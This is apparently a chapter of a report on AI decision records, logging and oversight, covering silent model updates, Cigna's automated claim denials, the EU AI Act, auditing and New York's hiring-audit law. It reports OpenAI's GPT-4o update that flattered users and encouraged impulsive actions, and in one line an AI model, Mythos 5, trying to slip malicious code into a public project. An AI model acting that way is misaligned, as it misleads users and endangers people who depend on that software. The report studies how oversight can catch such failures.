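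The largest developers publish longer documents, but outsiders often can't check the contents. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, because many of the indicators changed and companies were added, but some companies did disclose less. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computation it used for training, but didn't in 2025.

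Companies usually published test results, but often without enough detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. Without this, a reader of Alder 2's card couldn't tell whether the model would read 96% of figures correctly on new payslips or scored that well because it had seen many of the test payslips before. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines what 13 organisations publish about their models' effects after release and calls progress "uneven".

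### Is the documented model the one that answers?

If the lender rents its model, even a perfect card may describe a different system from the one that read file 20817. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, use that term for changes that materially affect what users see but that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. They searched the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to their own models:

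| What the company offers outsiders | Companies (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A list showing which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| A safety document that names the exact version tested | 1 |
| A way to verify that the model answering is the one tested | 0 |

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI's forty-page system card, a longer form of model card, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers can request a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the system card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a log that records only that name could refer to any of them.

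Anthropic is the only company in the fourth row, and Abraham and Bucknall give it partial credit. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that Anthropic tested the final released version, but some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. A customer who requests that version also has to trust that Anthropic is using the same weights, instructions and filters.

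Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, offers better identification by giving each version a content hash and keeping old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash during a test and request the same version later. She still has to trust Replicate to run the version she requests, but the hash can't be silently reassigned to a different version.

Outsiders can also test a model's behaviour for signs of a switch, but six of the nine companies have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Abraham and Bucknall want legal protection for tests done in good faith.

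One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence for each score. A zero means they found no public evidence, so a company may have better internal records. A related study, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, reviewed 13 developers and hosts and also found none whose public documents linked the tested model to the served one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

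A company that knows exactly which version it tested can still test for the wrong things. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

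OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before it released a model update. OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, tested for safety, had experienced staff talk to the updated model, and gave it to a small number of users to compare with the existing one. The behaviour tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the staff testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy, and none of the release checks tested for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

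People enjoy flattery, so a flattering model can get good ratings. The user trial was therefore poorly suited to catching this fault and may even have rewarded it. The training had a similar weakness because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

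Azarang grades release processes from 0, which requires nothing before a release, to 4, which requires a passed test and an approval that both refer to the content hash of what is being released. This update could have passed a grade 4 process. The log would accurately record the right model, good results and an authorised decision.

If the log had included the testers' doubts, a later reader would at least know that somebody had noticed something. It is easier in hindsight to say whether OpenAI should have stopped the release because of them. Testers may have had vague doubts about earlier updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI doesn't report how often that happened. A company that recorded such doubts at every release could compare them with what followed and learn how much weight to give them. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases based on such judgements even when the numbers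 look good. It also admitted that it had not actively announced the update and that its release notes contained too little about the changes.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

People at OpenAI reviewed the update, and the company overrode their doubts. The dispute at the US health insurer Cigna is over whether the people who approved decisions had reviewed them at all.

In March 2023, ProPublica described a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks each claim against Cigna's list of acceptable diagnoses for the test or treatment. If the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the software flags the claim for denial, and a Cigna doctor signs off. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told reporters that signing 50 at a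 time took about ten seconds.

Cigna disputes the 1.2 seconds, but the number of denials alone limits how long a doctor could have spent. A monthly scorecard showed that one doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Suppose she worked 40 eight-hour days and did nothing else:

```
working time           40 x 8 hours           = 1,152,000 seconds
most time per claim    1,152,000 / 121,000    = 9.5 seconds
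```

This assumes that the scorecard's figures are denials, as former Cigna doctors told ProPublica. Cigna did not answer the reporters' detailed questions about the figures.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Its July 2023 statement described PxDx as a simple process that speeds up payments to doctors for common procedures (Cigna, 2023). Its fullest answer is in a May 2025 court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). There Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and states that its doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

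That list doesn't include the patient's medical record, and the disagreement is over whether the reviewer should have read it. Nine seconds may be enough to confirm that a diagnosis code isn't on a list, but it isn't enough to read a patient's history and judge whether she needed the test. The timing data can show that a thorough review didn't happen, but a person has to decide whether Cigna owed its customers one.

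One of the denied claims was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a patient's vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside doctor then reviewed his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna paid. We can't estimate an error rate from a single case, and appeals would be a poor basis for an estimate because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

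Customers sued Cigna in a federal court in California in 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed their main claim, for benefits under the federal law on employee benefit plans, but let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and had broken California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides proposed that the customers ask the court in October to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, with arguments continuing until March 2027. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027 and had not yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

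### How much an approval is worth

Employee 0446 took four minutes and twenty-one seconds over file 20817, which is long enough to check an application form, two payslips and a credit report. But if the log shows that he approved 29 other refusals in the same period, he had less than nine seconds for each on average. An investigator should look at all of an officer's approvals together. The times can show that an officer had too little time for a careful review, but they can't prove that a careful review took place.

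The value of an officer's approval depends on how many of the model's errors he would catch. His rate of agreement with the model doesn't help much in judging this, because an officer who approves every recommendation may have an excellent model or may not be reading the files.

People often miss errors in AI records even when they are looking for them. Volunteers in the *Hearsay* tests caught 37% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 10% of the genuine ones. The experts who labelled the Who&When runs were unsure of many of their answers.

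Suppose 5% of the model's recommendations are wrong and the lender's officers are as good at spotting them as the *Hearsay* volunteers were at spotting altered records:

```
wrong and approved             5% x 63%              = 3.15%
right and approved             95% x 90%             = 85.5%
wrong, among those approved    3.15 / (3.15 + 85.5)  = 3.6%
```

Loan officers who performed like the volunteers would lower the error rate from 5% to 3.6%, but they would also send back one correct recommendation in ten. An officer who approved everything would leave the rate at 5%, and the approval fields in the log would look the same. The volunteers had a different task, with changes that the researchers had made hard to spot, so loan officers might do much better.

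The lender can measure the officers' catch rate by planting, say, 50 wrong recommendations in their queue and making sure no letter goes out for any they approve. If the officers catch 30, the estimate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. At that rate, and with the same false alarms, errors would fall to 2.3% of approved recommendations.

Human review worked in some of the other cases. The outside doctor in the Cigna dispute had the patient's medical record, and his decision didn't depend on Cigna's agreement. OpenAI's testers could talk to the model about anything, so they noticed something the automated tests had missed. A human reviewer rejected malicious code that Mythos 5 tried to get into a public software project. These reviewers had information or freedom that the automated check lacked, and two of them could also stop the decision.

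The lender could give its officers similar freedom. For one in twenty applications, chosen at random, it could hide the model's recommendation until the officer has read the file and entered his own decision. The log would then contain two separate judgements and the order in which they were made.

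## What do courts, regulators and auditors take records to prove?

If the loan applicant takes her complaint further, people outside the lender will read its records to answer different questions. A court may want to know what reasons the lender gave at the time, a regulator whether the lender kept the logs the law requires, and an auditor whether the lender's internal checks work. The lender could satisfy all three even if it should have given her the loan.

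### Five duties in the EU's AI Act

The main record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems used to assess a person's creditworthiness, so the Act would cover credit-screen 4.2 if the lender operated in the EU. Under the Act, the organisation that develops a system is its provider, and the organisation that uses it is its deployer. This lender trained its own model, so it would probably be both.

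| Article | Duty | What the records are evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life | How the system functioned, including signs of risk and substantial modifications |
| 19 | Providers keep those logs | The same, for the developer |
| 26 | Deployers monitor the system, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs | How the system operated in use |
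| 73 | Providers report serious incidents and investigate them | Whether the system caused the harm |
| 86 | Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a credit model, the article requires only that the system can record events relevant to risk and monitoring. It doesn't mention the policy version or the officer's reasons.

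*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough where people and AI share the work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody carried out. The lender's entry for file 20817 has this gap because it records the officer's approval but not his review.

activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 19* and the European Commission's text of *Article 26* set the same minimum retention period of six months. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and a lender making five-year loans would have trouble defending six months. But both articles send regulated financial institutions to financial-services law, under which they keep the logs with their other required documents.

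Under the European Commission's text of *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the system caused it or probably did. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or deployer becoming aware of the incident, within ten days if someone has died, and within two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. A mistaken refusal would not normally count as a serious incident. A postcode effect that amounted to unlawful ethnic discrimination might, because the Act's definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

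Fifteen days can be a short time to find the cause of a failure; Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the cause of one Claude Code bug. The Act therefore lets a provider send an incomplete report first. The provider must also investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. This helps preserve the system for an outside investigator who wants to replay it.

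*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision.

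In the loan example, whether the applicant can find an error depends on how detailed the lender's explanation is. If the credit bureau has mixed her up with someone else and the lender says only that her debts would reach 46% of her income, she may suspect a mistake but can't locate it. If the lender lists the debts, she can see which ones aren't hers and tell the lender, which couldn't have learned this from any log.

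### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. That July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's third annex, including credit. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

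The amendments did not postpone Articles 73 and 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, both took effect when the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system, so the two duties probably have little practical effect. The Commission's final guidance on incident reports was due in August 2025 but had still not appeared when the Forum wrote its guide in summer 2026.

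Systems already in use get a further exemption. If the lender puts credit-screen 4.2 into service before the new rules start, the rules will apply only if the lender later makes significant changes to the design, so an unchanged model might never have to meet Article 12. Public authorities, however, must make their high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendments also strengthen the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. It now supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, along with AI in very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, copy records, demand access to a system and appoint outside auditors. It can order a company to keep data, but that order cannot recover logs the company has already deleted. The Office has five years from an infringement to use its powers, while the minimum retention period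 for logs is six months, so a company could lawfully delete its logs and face an investigation four years later.

### A logging standard still in draft

The Act leaves the technical details of logging to standards. The international one is ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems. Voting closed on 11 February 2026 on an earlier draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025). Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that the standard had reached its final draft, and ISO/IEC's listing for the standard confirms this.

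The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a companion standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), meant to support the Act directly. It went out to national standards bodies for comment in May. According to VDE, the German engineering association, it covers how to choose which events to log, which events a deployer needs for monitoring, and what the instructions for use should contain. It refers to the international standard for details.

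Both standards tie logging to risk management, so an organisation has to decide what might go wrong and then log the events that would reveal it. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover risks that nobody has thought of. The developer of the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of need, for example, would have had no reason to log patients' blood pressure.

### Reasons given at the time

In the United States, a court judges a federal agency's decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery*, a dispute over the reorganisation of a utility company. The company's managers had bought shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering the reorganisation plan. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, saying that earlier court rulings on managers' duties required it to refuse.

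In 1943 the Supreme Court held that those rulings did not require this. The SEC's lawyers offered a different justification, but the Court would not consider it because the SEC had not relied on it when it made its decision. The SEC then reconsidered the case and refused again, this time based on its own experience and the law it administered. The Court upheld that decision in 1947.

The Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). In 2017 the department had ended DACA, a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children. Nine months later, a new secretary issued a memo with further reasons. The Court declined to consider any that didn't elaborate on the original ones. As Brandes explains, an agency may elaborate on its original reasons but not add new ones, partly so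 that challengers don't have to respond to reasons that keep changing. The Court found the original explanation inadequate because, among other things, the department had not considered keeping the protection from deportation while ending the programme's other benefits. It did not decide whether ending DACA was sound policy, and said so.

EU law makes a similar distinction. Public bodies must give reasons for their decisions, and the Court of Justice treats missing or inadequate reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance.

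These rules bind public bodies, not private lenders, but they show how a timestamped reason can be used. The log records that the model gave the 46% ratio as its reason at 10:02:19. Suppose the lender later notices that the applicant changed jobs three times in a year and argues that this justified the refusal. Under a rule like *Chenery*, the lender would have to defend the refusal on the basis of the 46% ratio or make a new decision. Even if the applicant won her case, the lender might refuse her again for a better reason.

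When a credit bureau has confused two people, the lender's stated reason can still be specific, timely and in line with its policy. A court that asked only whether the lender had given adequate reasons would then find nothing wrong, even though the decision relied on the wrong person's data.

An AI model can write an acceptable reason that played little part in its recommendation. The rule stops the lender from changing its stated reason, but it can't establish that this was the real reason. Brandes cites a related concern about English law from the legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe, who suggests that a named decision-maker may need some way to show that he didn't simply adopt the system's output. Employee 0446 would have only his approval to offer as evidence.

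### The Digital Services Act's statements of reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act requires an online platform that removes a post or suspends an account to send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must also submit a version without personal data to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026.

Brandes tested the database's format against his ten questions for a decision record. He matched each of the format's 35 fields to a question and graded how well the fields could answer it. He then put the same questions to his sample of 25 real statements:

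| Question | What the format can answer | Statements that answered in full (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what decided? | In full | 25 |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | In full | 25 |
| On what material? | In full | 7 |
| Under which rule, applied how? | In full | 7 |
| What was asserted, and by whom? | In part | 7 |
| What does the decision not establish? | In part | 0 |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Not at all | 0 |
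| What must stay true for the decision to hold? | Not at all | 1 |
| Can anyone re-derive it? | Not at all | 0 |
| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Not at all | 0 |

The format therefore covers four questions in full, two in part and four not at all. Its biggest gap, the lack of a field for how to appeal, is less serious than it looks because the law requires platforms to give the affected user this information directly. Brandes did not see the statements that users received, so his test can't show whether platforms did this.

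Most platforms in the sample used the field for explaining why the content broke the rule only to repeat the rule or name a category, although Brandes had expected most of them to use it properly. In one of the better statements, the platform named two permissions that a browser extension had requested but didn't use, which gives the extension's developer something specific to dispute or fix. In another, the platform admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that it could upload the form.

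Under a stricter definition of a specific reason, each of the three counts of seven in the table falls to one. No independent person repeated the grading. The sample takes one statement per platform, so a small marketplace counts as much as a site that files millions, and 7 in 25 is not an estimate for the whole database. The sample does show that platforms can fill in a required field without giving a reason.

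### Testing the checks and testing the results

Financial auditors distinguish tests of controls, which show whether an organisation's checks operate, from substantive tests, which show whether its figures are right. At the lender, the officer's approval is a control, and an auditor tests it by looking for an approval on each refusal. To test the figures, the auditor rereads the payslips and confirms the debts with the creditors.

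The US body that oversees company auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they usually produce. The weakest comes first:

| Procedure | At the lender | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the officer whether he reads every file | He says that he does |
| Observation | Sit with him for a morning | He reads files when an auditor is watching |
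| Inspection | Examine the log of approvals | Every refusal has an approval, at a plausible time |
| Reperformance | Review the same files independently | Whether a proper review would have reached the same result |

Under the board's rules, inquiry alone is never enough. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, similarly warns that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight under the AI Act, when they need a named reviewer with authority to intervene and a record of what happens when the system goes wrong. Many also have a policy on keeping logs but can't prove that it covers the AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

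A provenance log mainly gives an auditor records to inspect. Suppose the auditor picks 25 refusals at random and finds an approval on every one. If 11% of all refusals lacked an approval, the chance of this result would be only about 5% (0.89^25), so the true rate is probably below 11%. With a sample of 60, the same reasoning suggests a rate below about 5%. But even checking every refusal in the archive for an approval would not show her whether the model had misread any payslips.

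In auditing, reperformance means that someone other than the original performer does the work again, so replaying the model doesn't qualify. To check the debts, the auditor also needs a source that doesn't depend on the bureau's report.

### What auditors need to see

Auditors of AI can often cover only the first few items on that list. Ojewale and colleagues note that outside audits have exposed discrimination in AI systems, but that the auditors usually had only a limited view of a company's internal processes and logs. To address this problem, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed that companies audit their own systems before release. The auditors would work through five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, such as an account of the intended use, a map of the people involved and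 an analysis of how the system might fail.

In the first stage, someone at the lender would have to write down why a 40% debt limit is a good test of who will repay. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share the organisation's interests and may struggle to stay objective. The paper proposes a framework but doesn't measure whether it catches more faults.

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares kinds of access that outside auditors can have. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, which is enough to change the postcode in a file and count the refusals. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal values, so the auditor can search for failures more efficiently and test explanations of them. "Outside-the-box" access covers the code, training data, documentation and internal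 test results.

The lender's logs belong in that last group, and so does most of the evidence of faults that leave the logs looking normal. An auditor of the health algorithm would have needed its documentation to learn that it was designed to predict cost. Casper and colleagues suggest secure rooms, restricted remote access and legal agreements to address companies' worries about leaks. Their case for wider access is strong, though an auditor with full access can still investigate the wrong question.

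### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires bias audits of software that plays a large part in hiring and promotion decisions. An employer can use such a tool only if it has had an independent audit within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The audit's central figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. The audit also does not have to test whether the tool picks people who are good at the job, and software that chose candidates at random would score close to 1 for every group.

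For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer may decide that its software plays too small a part in its decisions to be covered, and it doesn't have to publish that judgement. A missing report could also mean that the employer uses no such software or is ignoring the law.

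Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*. Auditors described serious difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors. The law also left unclear who counts as an independent auditor. The researchers concluded that the law had not created an effective auditing regime.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city enforced the law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline to test it, three quarters of their calls about the tools went to the wrong place. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

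The department had also looked at 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors redid that work, rather than just confirming that it had taken place, and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same 32 companies. Some of these might have an explanation, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

### Reviewable records and rituals of checking

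Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) make a serious case in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that better records would make unsound decisions easier to challenge. Their approach borrows from the way courts review official decisions. They divide automated decision-making into commissioning, model building, the decisions themselves and later investigation, and want organisations to keep suitable records at every stage. Reviewers could then examine the whole process as well as single decisions.

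Records that cover commissioning answer one of the main objections to logs, which is that they begin after somebody has made the important choices. A commissioning record for the health algorithm would have stated that it predicted cost, and one for Robodebt should have included the legal advice on income averaging. Cobbe and colleagues propose that organisations record only information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who have to use it. They leave the format of the records to others, as Brandes points out.

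In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examines the spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. He argues that auditors increasingly checked an organisation's own systems of control instead of the work itself. Organisations responded by producing what auditors could check, which sometimes had little effect on the work and sometimes distorted it. Audits could still reassure the public, and when one failed, the usual response was to demand more auditing.

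Power's book interprets institutions and doesn't estimate how often audits fail, but several of the cases fit its interpretation. Platforms filled in a required "reasons" field without giving a reason, and a lottery can pass New York's audits. A lender that measured its compliance by the share of refusals an officer had approved would score 100% even if its officers approved every refusal without reading it.

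The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Cobbe and colleagues describe what a reviewer could do with good records, while Power describes what reviewers tend to do when they can do less. For subpostmasters convicted on Horizon's figures, the main obstacle was that they could not get the records they needed. In New York, both sets of officials could look at the same companies' websites, and the result depended on how thoroughly they looked.

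Contesting a decision also depends on someone choosing to complain. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a denial under its automated process. Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications, and 1% of the refusals are mistakes that a careful reader could spot from the file. If one in 20 wrongly refused applicants complains, and every complaint succeeds, the records help correct 50 of the 1,000 mistakes. A regulator who rereads 300 randomly chosen refusals has a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, even if nobody has complained, but she would need the applicants' payslips as well as the log.
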